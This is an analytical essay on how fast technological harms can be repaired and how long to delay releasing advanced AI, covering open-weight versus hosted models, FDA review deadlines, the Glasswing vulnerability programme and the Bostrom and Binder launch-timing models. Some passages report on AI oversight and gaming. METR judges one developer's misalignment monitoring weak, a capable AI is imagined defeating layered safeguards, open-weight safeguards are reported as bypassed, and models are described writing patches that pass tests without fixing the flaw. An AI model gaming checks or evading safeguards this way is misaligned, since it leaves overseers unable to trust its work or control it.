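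Research can lock in a design even without lobbying. Suppose two designs start out equally good, and researchers spend ten years improving one of them by 2 per cent a year. That design is then 22 per cent better than the other. If people discover that it is harmful and all the researchers switch to the alternative, the alternative will take another ten years to catch up at the same pace. In the meantime, users must accept either the harm or a worse product. Each further year of research on the harmful design adds a year to the transition.

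Gans (2024), in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, gives two historical examples. Electric and petrol cars competed in the early twentieth century, and petrol won. People knew for decades that petrol cars polluted more, but only recently began to switch in significant numbers. Nuclear reactors could be cooled with either ordinary "light" water or heavy water. Heavy-water reactors initially cost less to run and were probably safer, but the developers of nuclear submarines chose light water. Private companies then built on that work to generate electricity, and other designs fell behind.

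The examples fit the mechanism, but they do not show how much of the delay came from lost research. Electric cars, for instance, also needed better batteries. In Gans's theoretical model, however, further research on the harmful design can make it so useful that its benefits exceed its harms. The design would then move from the bad state to the good one with its harm as large as before, and those who suffer the harm might not see this as a solution.

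### Harms that people reduced at full scale

The chemist Thomas Midgley invented both leaded petrol and freon, one of the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) that damage the ozone layer. Both products were very widely used by the time governments decided that their harms outweighed their benefits. According to Gans, regulation pushed companies towards unleaded petrol and other refrigerants, which cost more at the time, and also stimulated research to improve these alternatives. CFCs were one of the slower and more contentious cases because researchers first had to discover the damage to the ozone layer. But once manufacturers had a substitute, the number of refrigerators already in the world did little to stop them from using it in new ones, since owners had no reason to care which gas was inside.

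How quickly the harms from coal plants can be reduced depends heavily on whether owners can modify plants already in service. *Social Control of Technological Risks* cites estimates that respiratory illness from coal-fired power killed 23,600 Americans in 2004 and 13,200 in 2010. It attributes this fall of 44 per cent, or about 9 per cent a year, to tighter controls. Owners can add filters and scrubbers to old plants instead of waiting 40 years for new ones. They can also remove carbon dioxide from the same chimneys, but Tong and colleagues describe this as tremendously expensive. A power plant can therefore have a fairly high mitigation rate for one harm and a very low rate for another, even though the scale of the technology is the same.

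In aviation, wider use seems to have directly helped reduce harm. The same article says that fatal accidents have declined over decades and that the industry meticulously tracks non-fatal failures. More flights produce more of these failures for investigators to learn from. Aircraft designs are highly standardised, so an improvement to one aircraft can be applied to many others. Airlines also have few reasons to oppose safety in general, though they may argue about the details. Under these conditions the mitigation rate can rise with scale, contrary to Koh and Sanguanmoo's assumption.

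The fall in aviation accidents does not prove that growth made flying safer. Aviation grew larger and older at the same time, and part of the improvement came from technology that would have arrived even with fewer flights. The cases that support Collingridge's view have the same problem, since resistance to change may have grown because people had used a technology for a long time, not because so many people used it. To separate the effects of age and scale, researchers would need to compare similar technologies that reached different scales at the same age.

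Civilian nuclear power is a less straightforward success. Collingridge saw it as the strongest example of the dilemma, but *Social Control of Technological Risks* argues that its safety record has been remarkably good. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania released so little radiation that the projected number of deaths is zero. Chernobyl killed about 35 people soon after, and radiation is projected to kill 4,000 more, far fewer than American coal plants killed in 2004 alone. The article credits redundant safety systems, trained operators and strict routines. Much of this protection was built into the plants from the start, so the record is better evidence for the value of preparing before deployment than for the value of making repairs afterwards.

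In all these successes, people had time to correct the harm. They put millions of polluting cars on the road and made them cleaner later, and the air recovered. By the article's own account, this counts as success only if nature is resilient enough not to collapse suddenly in the meantime. The aviation industry can learn from a crash because the crash destroys only one plane. A high mitigation rate after deployment is of little use if the first serious failure ruins everything.

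### Hosted and open AI models

A *hosted* AI model stays on the developer's computers. The developer of an *open-weight* model publishes its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), so anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy.

Hosting a model gives its developer several ways to reduce harm after release. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) describes two that were already common: limits on how many outputs a user can generate, and filters that return a blank response to unsafe requests. The developer can also replace the model with an improved one. All customers receive it at once, so installing it takes about the same work however many there are. As in aviation, more users may also reveal more faults. For purely technical faults, the mitigation rate of a hosted model therefore probably stays flat or rises as the number of users grows.

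The developer can also withdraw the model. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and they returned on 1 July, according to an October analysis in Lawfare. The episode shows that a government can get a leading company to take hosted models out of service, at least for 19 days. It is weaker evidence about a system that hospitals or banks have relied on for five years. The developer could still switch that system off, but the disruption to customers might make a government unwilling to ask.

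Withdrawing a model, like pausing before its release, prevents exposure for a time but does not by itself fix the model, so the danger returns if the model is restored unchanged.

The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone use it. Suppose a model sometimes gives dangerous advice by accident and can also help criminals write convincing fraudulent messages. The developer releases a version that fixes both problems, and 90 per cent of honest users install it within a year. If they are typical of honest users, accidents fall by about 90 per cent. Fraud may not fall at all, because criminals have good reason to keep the old version. Openness might even help accidental faults get fixed faster, since outside researchers can examine the model and publish improvements. But once people who want to misuse the model have a copy, changing the model does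 almost nothing to reduce deliberate misuse.

Society can still reduce its exposure, for example if banks get better at detecting fraud. The overall mitigation rate for misuse then depends on how quickly defenders can protect themselves, no longer on the developer. This rate will fall further for some kinds of misuse than for others, because a bank can tighten its checks in weeks while other defences may take years to build.

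The first few downloads of a downloadable model may remove most of the developer's control over misuse, so slowing the growth in downloads would do little to preserve it. With a hosted model, the developer keeps technical control throughout, and the reason for caution is that customers gradually become more dependent on the model.

### Which features matter

In these cases, the number of users is a rather poor predictor of how hard the harms are to repair. It matters more whether a remedy can reach the units already in use, and whether the people who control those units have a reason to apply it. The table shows how the mitigation rate would probably change as deployment grows in each case. The directions are judgments based on the cases above, since nobody has measured the rate at several scales.

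| Feature of the technology | Mitigation rate as deployment grows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Owners can hardly modify installed equipment | Drops at installation, then stays roughly flat | Carbon dioxide from power plants |
| Users stay because other users do | Falls for individual exit, but perhaps not for collective action | TikTok |
| Research goes only to the leading design | Falls as the lead grows | Petrol cars |
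| People who misuse it can keep an old copy | Falls close to zero for the copy at an early stage | Open-weight AI models |
| Owners can modify equipment in service | Stays roughly flat | Respiratory illness from coal plants |
| Use reveals faults and one remedy reaches every unit | Can rise until few faults remain | Aviation, some faults in hosted AI models |

Several features can apply at once, so a hosted AI model may become easier to repair technically but harder to regulate politically as it spreads. Koh and Sanguanmoo's assumption is reasonable for many of the harms in the table but wrong as a general rule. Where repair does slow down, it often does so at a particular event, such as building a plant or publishing a file.

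### More capable technology

Evidence from deployment does not reliably predict what happens as developers make a technology more capable. A very capable AI model with only a hundred testers may be hard to make safe, even if it is easy to switch off.

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, present a philosophical argument that protection becomes less adequate as AI grows more powerful. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Chalk improves the climber's grip, but this only lets the climber get higher and have a worse fall. Similarly, they argue, if AI is certain to fail at some point, and a more powerful system does more damage when it fails, safety measures that postpone the first failure will make that failure worse. They define a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths. They consider the conclusion highly implausible but find the premises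 hard to reject, so they offer the argument as a puzzle.

Halving the yearly risk of an AI failure can double the expected damage from the first failure if AI grows more powerful in the meantime. Suppose the power of AI starts at 1 and grows by 20 per cent a year, and damage is proportional to power. If the chance of a first failure is 50 per cent each year, the expected power at that failure is 0.5 / (1 − 0.5 × 1.2) = 1.25. If safety measures halve the yearly chance to 25 per cent, the expected power is 0.25 / (1 − 0.75 × 1.2) = 2.5.

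The result depends on power continuing to grow in the meantime. If people hold it at 1, the first failure does the same damage with or without the safety measures, but the measures postpone it from the second year to the fourth on average. That delay gives others time to prepare ways to limit the damage. The argument is therefore a reason to worry about safety work that developers use to justify faster progress, but not a good reason to reject safety work under a cap on capability.

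Cappelen and colleagues also see serious difficulties with the reply that people can limit the damage when AI fails. Every protection depends at some point on fallible people or equipment, which limits its reliability. Safety also requires a precision that destruction doesn't. They compare safety to darts, where hitting the inner tenth of the bullseye can be more than ten times as hard as hitting the bullseye. If developers use AI to improve protection, its protective and destructive abilities may both grow, but a disaster could happen if the destructive abilities are ahead even briefly.

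The first difficulty is less decisive than it sounds, because imperfect protections can be combined. Two independent safeguards that each stop 99 per cent of failures will together stop 99.99 per cent. Nuclear plants rely on this kind of redundancy. However, the calculation fails if a single cause can defeat both safeguards, and a capable AI system trying to get past them might find one. The other two difficulties are plausible, but they rest on analogies, and the paper does not estimate how fast protection and danger grow.

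Suppose a new model is twice as dangerous. By Gan's figures for safety research in the previous section, a laboratory devoting all its computing power to safety would then need about 20 months instead of 17, because it would have to halve the danger once more. Reducing the danger takes longer for the more capable model even though each month of research achieves as much as before. But if the stronger model also helps researchers work about 17 per cent faster, they finish in the same time, and with any greater speed-up they finish sooner.

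Whether the mitigation rate falls with capability thus depends on whether the amount of danger to remove grows faster than the speed of removing it. The history of power plants and aircraft is of little use in predicting this, because those technologies were not used to repair themselves. It is more useful for understanding deployment, where the developer of a hosted model can keep the rate from falling much by retaining control and not letting customers become too dependent on the model. A regulator could therefore have good reason to delay training a more capable model while allowing an existing hosted model to reach more users.

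## What time before release has bought in practice

The earlier examples used an invented mitigation rate of 0.20 a year. To measure a real one, researchers need a case in which people held a product back, worked to reduce its dangers in the meantime and recorded what they fixed. The closest cases come from medicines and software. American drug reviewers have worked faster or slower for reasons that had little to do with the drugs, and in 2026 Anthropic held back an AI model while others fixed software it could attack.

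### Medicines

An American company cannot sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. In 1992 Congress allowed the FDA to charge drug companies fees and hire more reviewers, and the agency accepted deadlines for its reviews in return. After a 1997 revision, the deadlines were 10 months for a standard application and 6 for a priority one, according to Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008). Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

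Reviewers take longer over drugs that worry them, so comparing fast reviews with slow ones would be misleading. Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn tried to avoid this problem in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008) by studying the FDA's review deadlines. Using approval times for all the drugs with new active ingredients that the FDA reviewed between 1950 and 2004, they found that approvals clustered just before deadlines. According to the trade magazine MM+M, 14 per cent of the 97 drugs that the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline later had serious safety problems, compared with 3 per cent of 216 others.

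That is a large difference, but only about 20 drugs had problems. Part of the difference may also arise because reviewers approve the easy cases early and leave the doubtful ones until the deadline. The late approvals would then include more dangerous drugs even if the deadline did no damage. And a drug that the FDA approves in month nine has had a longer review than one it approves in month five, so the result is about reviewers running out of time, which can happen in a long review as well as a short one.

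Olson (2008), in *The risk we bear*, tested the effect of review speed more directly by counting serious adverse reactions to drugs approved between 1990 and 2001. After adjusting for each drug's level of use, its patients' conditions, its novelty and whether it had already gone on sale abroad, Olson found that faster reviews were associated with a higher number of serious reactions and, in one estimate, with 11 per cent more deaths from them. The fees themselves made little difference once Olson accounted for review speed.

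But *Do Faster FDA Drug Reviews Adversely Affect Patient Safety?* (Grabowski, 2008) found no significant link between review time and serious adverse events in nearly the same drugs, those introduced between 1992 and 2002. Drugs that were more novel did have more serious adverse events. The estimated effect of speed therefore seems to depend on how researchers adjust for differences between drugs.

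Grabowski also points out that the FDA gained staff and money as its reviews got shorter. A month of review in 2001 may have involved more work than one in 1991. Carpenter and colleagues, quoted in Psychiatric Times, thought that "relying more on staffing and less on deadlines" would keep reviews efficient without the added risk.

Faster reviews may have been worth it even if they caused some harm. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2005), in *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA*, estimated that quicker access to drugs under the 1992 law saved the equivalent of 180,000 to 310,000 years of life. (The 2008 journal version put the low end at 140,000.) Their deliberately pessimistic estimate of the harm was 56,000 years of life lost to drugs that companies later withdrew for safety reasons. This leaves out harm from drugs that stayed on the market, but the total harm would have to be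 at least two and a half times that estimate to cancel the benefit.

None of these studies measures the mitigation rate, because a drug review mostly sorts drugs without changing them. Suppose companies submit 100 drugs, of which 10 are dangerous. If a longer review leads the FDA to refuse 4 of the dangerous ones, the dangerous share of the drugs on sale falls from 10 per cent to 6.25 per cent. But each drug is as dangerous as before, so the extra time has only provided information and λ0 is zero. Mitigation would occur if reviewers instead found doses and warnings that made those 4 drugs safe. The dangerous share would then fall to 6 per cent, and patients would get 4 additional useful drugs.

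In practice, drug reviews screen out some bad products and improve others. The safety problems that Carpenter and colleagues counted included withdrawals, which a better review might have prevented by rejecting the drug, and severe warnings added only after approval, which a better review might have put on the label from the start. The drug studies give some support for waiting to screen out bad products, but much less for waiting to improve them.

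### Project Glasswing

Software offers better evidence of repair, because a patch changes the software itself. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first AI model able to build sophisticated attacks on software from start to finish by itself. Anthropic did not release the model to the public, but gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing so they could find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had a similar model. Roughly 50 organisations had joined by late May, according to Open Source For You's *IBM Joins Project Glasswing Amid 10,000+ Flaw Discovery*.

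On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. Defenders thus had a nine-week head start over the public.

Outsiders can follow only part of the repair work. Anthropic scanned open-source software and reported flaws to the people who maintain each project. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count on a dashboard and lists individual flaws in a public ledger. VulnCheck, a security company, has followed these figures critically in a series of posts, including *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). The table combines the two sources. Its May figures for reports and patches come from a copy of the dashboard text that Openwall (2026) preserved.

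| Date in 2026 | Possible flaws found | Reported to maintainers | Patched, by Anthropic's count | Marked "fixed" in the ledger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May | 23,019 | 1,596 | 97 | – |
| 8 September | 26,153 | about 2,300 | – | 202 |
| 2 November | 37,966 | 5,087 | 629 | 217 |

By 22 May, more than two thirds of the way through the nine weeks, maintainers had patched only 6 per cent of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them.

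The two counts for November differ. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reported VulnCheck's figures of 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, which puts the share fixed at about 4 per cent. Anthropic counted 629 patches, or about 12 per cent. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) found both figures correct. Anthropic's higher count includes every flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, even if they never answered the report, so it is the better measure of repair. Cornelißen also notes that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data. At the end of the month, *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (EconoTimes, 2026) still gave Anthropic's figure as 629.

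Neither count includes the flaws that companies fixed in their own products. Mozilla patched 271 flaws in Firefox that it had found with help from Mythos. Anthropic wrote in an early update on the programme that the latest release from the security firm Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times as many patches as usual. These repairs may well matter more than the public ones, though companies choose which successes to announce.

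The public figures allow a rough estimate of the repair rate. Between 22 May and 2 November, a period of 0.45 years, maintainers patched 532 more flaws. The number of reported flaws still waiting for a patch rose from about 1,500 to 4,460, so on average about 3,000 were waiting. Each therefore had a repair rate of about 532 / (3,000 × 0.45) = 0.4 a year, or one chance in three of a patch within twelve months. (Many of the reports came late in the period, so the average number waiting was probably lower and the rate nearer 0.5.)

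This is twice the 0.20 in the earlier examples, but it applies to a single flaw, and an attacker needs only one unpatched flaw. If a program has three such flaws and each is patched independently, the chance that all three are patched within a year is only about 4 per cent. The danger from the whole program can therefore fall much more slowly than the list of patches suggests.

Most of this period also came after the June release, so the estimate is closer to λ1, the rate after deployment, than to λ0. The count of 97 is almost the only evidence on the head start itself, and it amounts to at most about two patches a day from the launch to 22 May. From then until November, maintainers released about three a day. General release did not visibly slow their work, and under the earlier formula a long delay is worthwhile mainly if release would slow it. But the number of flaws waiting for a patch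 tripled, so each flaw's chance of repair may have fallen. If it did, the likely cause is the large number of reports from Anthropic's own scanning, which could have continued without the release.

Nobody knows how many of these flaws maintainers would have fixed without the programme. In some cases other people had already done the work. According to VulnCheck, the security company AISLE found a flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, and supplied a fix well before Anthropic reported it. Between September and November the number of duplicates in Anthropic's ledger rose from 2 to 1,670. VulnCheck attributes this to other people increasingly finding and fixing flaws that have been sitting in the queue, though some duplicates may be flaws that Anthropic's models found twice.

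A comparison group would have helped. Anthropic could not report every flaw at once, so it could have paired similar flaws and randomly chosen which of each pair to report first. Instead, it prioritized the most serious flaws, which is sensible for security but means the repair rate of the reported flaws may not apply to the rest. Even this experiment would have measured only the effect of reporting flaws early, because Anthropic could have sent the same reports while selling the model to everyone. The restriction also kept attackers from using the model while maintainers were working.

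### Flaws that nobody was repairing

Most of the flaws in the table received no repair work before release. By November Anthropic's models had found 37,966 possible flaws, and outside security firms had checked 6,376 of them, or about 17 per cent. The firms confirmed 94 per cent of those they checked, but fewer than a third of the confirmed flaws had then been reported to maintainers. Anthropic reported another 3,225 directly to maintainers without this check, so some of these may not be real.

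Anthropic wrote in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that it was "bottlenecked on our human capacity" to check what the models found. While a flaw waits to be checked, it is very unlikely to be mitigated unless someone else happens to find it, however long the public release is delayed. Adding people to check the flaws might have achieved more than extending the restriction by weeks.

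They would then have run into the next bottleneck, which is that maintainers also have limited time. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they needed longer to design patches. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the file-transfer program curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic, according to Poireault. By VulnCheck's count, 34 of these were public by early November. The curl project had rejected 19 of the 34 because they weren't vulnerabilities, confirmed 6 as low in severity, and not yet assessed the other 9. If reports like these take hours to check, sending more of them can delay the repair of serious flaws.

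AI may eventually write the patches as well as find the flaws. *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, by Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, tested ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on repairing six serious and complicated flaws. A patch counted as successful only if it blocked every known way of exploiting the flaw and did not wrongly change what the program did. Both models had a low success rate. They often blocked some routes and left others open, or added checks that passed the tests without removing the cause. The models are no longer the newest and six hard flaws are a small sample, but the experiment shows why a count of patches can overstate mitigation. A bad patch can even make things worse if people believe it has fixed the problem.

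The count can also overstate the danger that the patches removed. VulnCheck traced 442 published vulnerabilities to Anthropic and found that attackers had used only two of them. Maintainers may have fixed the others in time, or attackers may have had easier ways in. In an analysis that Cornelißen cites, Claude rated 91.5 per cent of its findings as critical or high in severity, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 per cent.

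### Adaptation buffers

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, introduced the term *adaptation buffer* in 2025 in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. The buffer is the time between the first demonstration of an AI capability and the point at which it becomes widely available, as The Cognitive Revolution summarises it in *Helen Toner*. Toner argues for accepting that dangerous capabilities will spread and using the buffer to prepare. She considers this more realistic, and less authoritarian, than trying to keep them out of the wrong hands for good, which people who worry about misuse often want to do.

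A buffer can exist even if nobody delays anything, because rivals need time to catch up with the leading developer. The leader can shorten this buffer by publishing its model, but cannot extend it once someone else publishes an equivalent.

For Mythos Preview, that point came after about five months, when the Chinese company Zhipu AI published the files of its model GLM-5.3. That model produced working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). In simulated tests by Fasano and colleagues, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time. The same techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards, so the June release probably did not end the buffer for most attackers.

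Five months is well short of the 1.05 years that Commey assumed sophisticated attackers would need to find a substitute, though one case is weak evidence about the average. At a repair rate of 0.4 a year, a reported flaw has about a 15 per cent chance of being patched within five months. A buffer that short mainly helps people who are ready to start work on the first day.

Blanco also cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who noted that nobody had publicly linked a serious attack to GLM-5.3 by 6 October, more than a month after its release. Defenders may have used the buffer well, but it is equally possible that attackers were slow to adopt the model or kept quiet about using it, or that the danger was smaller than Anthropic feared.

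Individual flaws have a similar buffer, because researchers who report one usually keep it secret for a fixed period so that the maintainer can fix it before attackers learn of it. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) announced that from January 2027 the company will cut this period from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws, because when one AI model can find a flaw, another is increasingly likely to find it too. Suppose, for illustration, that someone else finds a typical flaw after 60 days on average, with the same chance each day. A 90-day period would then keep the flaw secret for about 47 days on average, and a 30-day period for about 24, so the extra 60 days would add only about 23 days of secrecy.

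The shorter period pressures maintainers to work faster, and some flaws will still take longer to fix. Anthropic makes an exception for software that is hard to update, such as that in critical infrastructure, and will agree on a timetable with the supplier.

A leak can also end the secrecy. In October 2026 the team behind PHP, a programming language that runs on about 70 per cent of websites whose server language is known, was preparing fixes for two flaws that let attackers take over a server. It planned to release them on 21 October at 2 pm GMT. *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch* (Poireault, 2026) reports that a day earlier, a user of the forum Hacker News posted the flaws' secret identifiers and said which versions they affected. Government security agencies told organisations to get ready to patch immediately. The EU's agency advised those that could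 not to consider taking affected applications off the public internet until a fix was available.

The leak shortened the period of secrecy by about a day, but attackers may already have known about the flaws. Arghire (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* that the first attempts to exploit them took place on 17 October, three days before the post. Large-scale attempts began soon after the fixes came out. Publishing a fix also shows attackers what to look for, so defenders then race to install it before attackers exploit the flaw.

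Many operators were not ready for that race. They spent the day working out whether they ran PHP at all, where to get the corrected version and how to tell whether it was in place, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). Many servers were running outdated versions of PHP. Another week of secrecy would have helped these operators only if someone had used it to prepare them, and it is hard to prepare millions of people for a danger while keeping it secret. Still, five days after the fixes, SC Media UK had found no reports of mass exploitation, though attackers had broken into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers.

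### Low risk without much repair

Outsiders can at least count the patches for software flaws, but Anthropic's alignment work has no comparable list of fixes, so they have to judge the company's overall assessment of the risk. Anthropic claimed that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, examined this claim in October in its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

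METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

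If METR is right, a low risk today is poor evidence that earlier time for safety work was well spent. Suppose two developers each face a 1 in 1,000 chance of a catastrophe. The first has a model that would have a 1 in 100 chance of causing one without safeguards, and its safeguards stop nine in ten. The second has a weaker model, with a 1 in 900 chance without safeguards, and its safeguards stop only one in ten. If each builds a new model with a 1 in 10 chance without safeguards and keeps the same safeguards, the first developer's risk rises to 1 in 100 and the second's to 9 in 100.

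METR's review does not put Anthropic at either of these points or estimate how fast the company's safeguards are improving. Estimating that rate would require repeated tests of both the safeguards and the training, using models of similar capability so that an improvement could not be due to the models being too weak to do harm. Without such tests, a developer that asks for six months to make its next model safer has no measured rate of mitigation from which to estimate what six months would achieve.

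## What waiting costs and how long it should last

Even a developer that had measured its rate of mitigation would need to compare the repairs with what is lost by waiting. The earlier examples treated this loss as a fixed yearly benefit, g, that the company gives up. In practice the loss has several parts, and the largest may be the lives lost because of the delay.

About 170,000 people die every day, according to Bostrom, or 62 million a year. If a technology could prevent one in a hundred of these deaths, each year of delay would mean 620,000 more deaths. A delay can also leave people exposed to disasters that the technology would have prevented, such as a pandemic that an AI system could have stopped by designing a vaccine in time.

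Slower growth costs little at first, but the loss continues. If income per head is $90,000 and grows by 1.9 per cent one year instead of 2, each person is $90 poorer that year. Later growth starts from a lower base, so people are slightly poorer in every following year too. Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, estimates that the average dollar spent on science does about 70 times as much good as a dollar given to someone who earns $50,000. A policy that slowed science in general would therefore give up large benefits.

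The simplest models of how long to wait assume that a developer has a finished system, can launch it only once, and has no dangerous earlier version in use.

### Disasters that happen while people wait

Bostrom credits a minimal model of this kind to Binder's *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (2021). It counts only whether humanity survives. Each year there is a chance b that something other than AI wipes humanity out. A launch fails with probability p, and then everyone dies. If it succeeds, the AI protects humanity from all other dangers for good. Safety research lowers p at a proportional rate γ, so the chance that a launch after t years ends well is

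e^(−b·t) × (1 − p0·e^(−γ·t)),

where p0 is the launch risk today. The first factor is the chance of surviving until the launch, and the second is the chance that the launch succeeds.

Waiting a little longer lowers the launch risk by γp per year. It also exposes humanity to the background danger b, which matters only in the 1 − p of cases where the launch would have worked. The two effects are equal when γp = b(1 − p), so humanity should launch when the risk has fallen to

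p = b/(b + γ).

If b is 0.1 per cent a year and the launch risk falls by 10 per cent a year, this is 0.001/0.101, or about 1 per cent. If the launch risk starts at 10 per cent, humanity should wait 23 years, which raises its chance of a good outcome from 90 to nearly 97 per cent.

The answer depends heavily on b. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also use 0.1 per cent for today's hazard, but cite an estimate that natural causes contribute less than 1 in 870,000 a year. If natural causes were the only background danger, humanity should wait about 91 years. The case for launching within a few decades therefore rests almost entirely on human-made dangers, such as nuclear weapons and engineered diseases, and on the hope that AI would remove them.

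A single government may be in more danger than humanity as a whole. One that fears nuclear war might put its yearly chance of destruction at 1 per cent. The formula then gives 0.01/0.11, so this government would accept a launch risk of about 9 per cent. If the launch risk started at 10 per cent, it would wait less than a year.

Binder warns that sharing safety techniques may increase the total risk, because a technique might bring the danger below the 9 per cent that the government accepts while leaving it well above the 1 per cent that would be best for humanity.

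This warning also requires that someone more careful would otherwise have launched first. For example, a careful developer's system might have a 3 per cent launch risk, while the threatened government's has a 40 per cent risk because it lacks the developer's technique. Both risks fall by 10 per cent a year. If the developer keeps the technique secret, it launches after 11 years at a risk of 1 per cent, about four years before the government would be ready. Including the background danger during the wait, the total risk is 2.1 per cent. If the developer shares the technique, the government launches at once and the risk is 3 per cent. But if only the government could ever launch, sharing would reduce the danger, because otherwise the government would eventually launch at a risk of 9 per cent.

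The model also implies that humanity should eventually launch even a very dangerous system. The background danger, b, never falls in the model, so extinction is certain if people wait forever, and any chance of success is better than none. If safety never improves, they should launch immediately, even at a risk of 99 per cent. This conclusion fails if people can reduce the background danger in other ways, such as arms control or better vaccines.

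### What people alive today would gain

Bostrom considers when to launch superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) from the standpoint of people alive now. On this *person-affecting* view, a death from old age is a loss, just as a death caused by AI is, but people who might be born later do not count.

The average person alive today has about 40 years left. Bostrom supposes that successful superintelligence would give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 per cent a year. Life expectancy would then be around 1,400 years. If an immediate launch kills everyone with probability x, people would live an average of (1 − x) × 1,400 more years, compared with 40 if nobody ever launches. Launching gives the higher average as long as x is below 97 per cent.

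That figure assumes a medical revolution. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the break-even risk would be 33 per cent. The calculation also treats 1,400 years of life as 35 times as good as 40, but Bostrom acknowledges that few people would accept a coin toss that would either double their remaining years or kill them immediately.

The 97 per cent also answers a narrow question, whether to launch now or never. If safety research continues, people can do better by waiting. Bostrom's formula says to launch when the risk has fallen to

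(m0 − m1)/(m0 + r),

where m0 is today's yearly death rate of 2.5 per cent, m1 is the death rate after a successful launch, and r is the rate at which the launch risk falls. This is almost the same as Binder's formula, but each person's ordinary chance of dying replaces humanity's chance of extinction. When the launch risk falls by 10 per cent a year, people should launch at a risk of 18.6 per cent. With a background danger of 0.1 per cent, Binder's formula puts the figure at about 1 per cent.

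The table gives some of Bostrom's best waiting times in years. The figures in brackets apply if people discount the future by 3 per cent a year.

| Yearly fall in launch risk | Launch risk today: 20% | Launch risk today: 50% | Launch risk today: 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 (0) | 0 (never launch) | 0 (never launch) |
| 1% | 0 (0) | 0 (29.1) | 31.4 (92.9) |
| 10% | 0.7 (2.6) | 9.4 (11.3) | 15.5 (17.4) |
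| 50% | 2.6 (2.6) | 3.9 (3.9) | 4.8 (4.9) |
| 90% | 1.3 (1.3) | 1.7 (1.7) | 2.0 (2.0) |

(Bostrom's own table has 14.3 where this one has 31.4. That seems to be a copying error, since 14.3 is also the entry beside it and the formula gives 31.4.)

The middle column shows why both very slow and very fast safety progress favour an early launch. During a year's wait, about 2.5 per cent of people die of ordinary causes. When the launch risk is 50 per cent, half of them, or about 1.2 per cent of the population, would have survived a launch. If safety progress is 1 per cent a year, the wait lowers the launch risk by only half a percentage point, which is too little to offset those deaths. If progress is 10 per cent, the risk falls by 5 points and waiting is clearly worthwhile. If progress is 90 per cent, the risk is down to 0.5 per cent after two years, so waiting longer can reduce it very little.

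Discounting lengthens the wait in this model, because most of the benefit of a successful launch lies centuries away. At 3 per cent a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth about 33 undiscounted years, and one of 40 years is worth about 18. The long life is worth less than twice as much as the ordinary one, so people have less reason to gamble for it. If the choice is between launching now and never launching, the break-even risk drops from 97 to 44 per cent.

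The effect weakens, and eventually reverses, if superintelligence also makes life better. The improvement starts at launch, so an impatient person does not want to postpone it. If life after launch were twice as good, the best wait for a 50 per cent launch risk in the 10 per cent row would fall from 11.3 years to 6.7.

People of different ages would disagree about the launch date even if they agreed on all the facts. With 10 per cent progress, a launch risk of 50 per cent and no discounting, someone with 10 years left to live should want to wait about four months, while someone with 60 years left should want to wait nearly 13 years. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst off would bring the date forward, since the old and the sick have less to lose and less time to wait.

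Medical advances that don't depend on superintelligence would justify a longer delay. Bostrom imagines people becoming confident that such advances will slow ageing by 90 per cent within five years. They could then wait 50 years for safety research with less risk of dying than they would face in a ten-year wait today. Delaying a technology deprives people only of the benefits they cannot get in another way.

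A delay might also last longer than anyone intended. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer at the edge of cold water who keeps deciding to get in a little later. Even if no individual behaves like this, the people in charge may always be fairly young and healthy, and each new group may prefer to wait a few more decades. Competition between developers would probably prevent this, but a single international body that controlled the launch date might keep postponing it.

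### People not yet born

The main objection to Bostrom's result is that it leaves out future generations. If humanity survives, far more people may live in the future than are alive now, and extinction would prevent all of those lives, while an ordinary death would not. Someone who cares mainly about the long-term future should therefore go back to Binder's formula, where only extinction counts against waiting.

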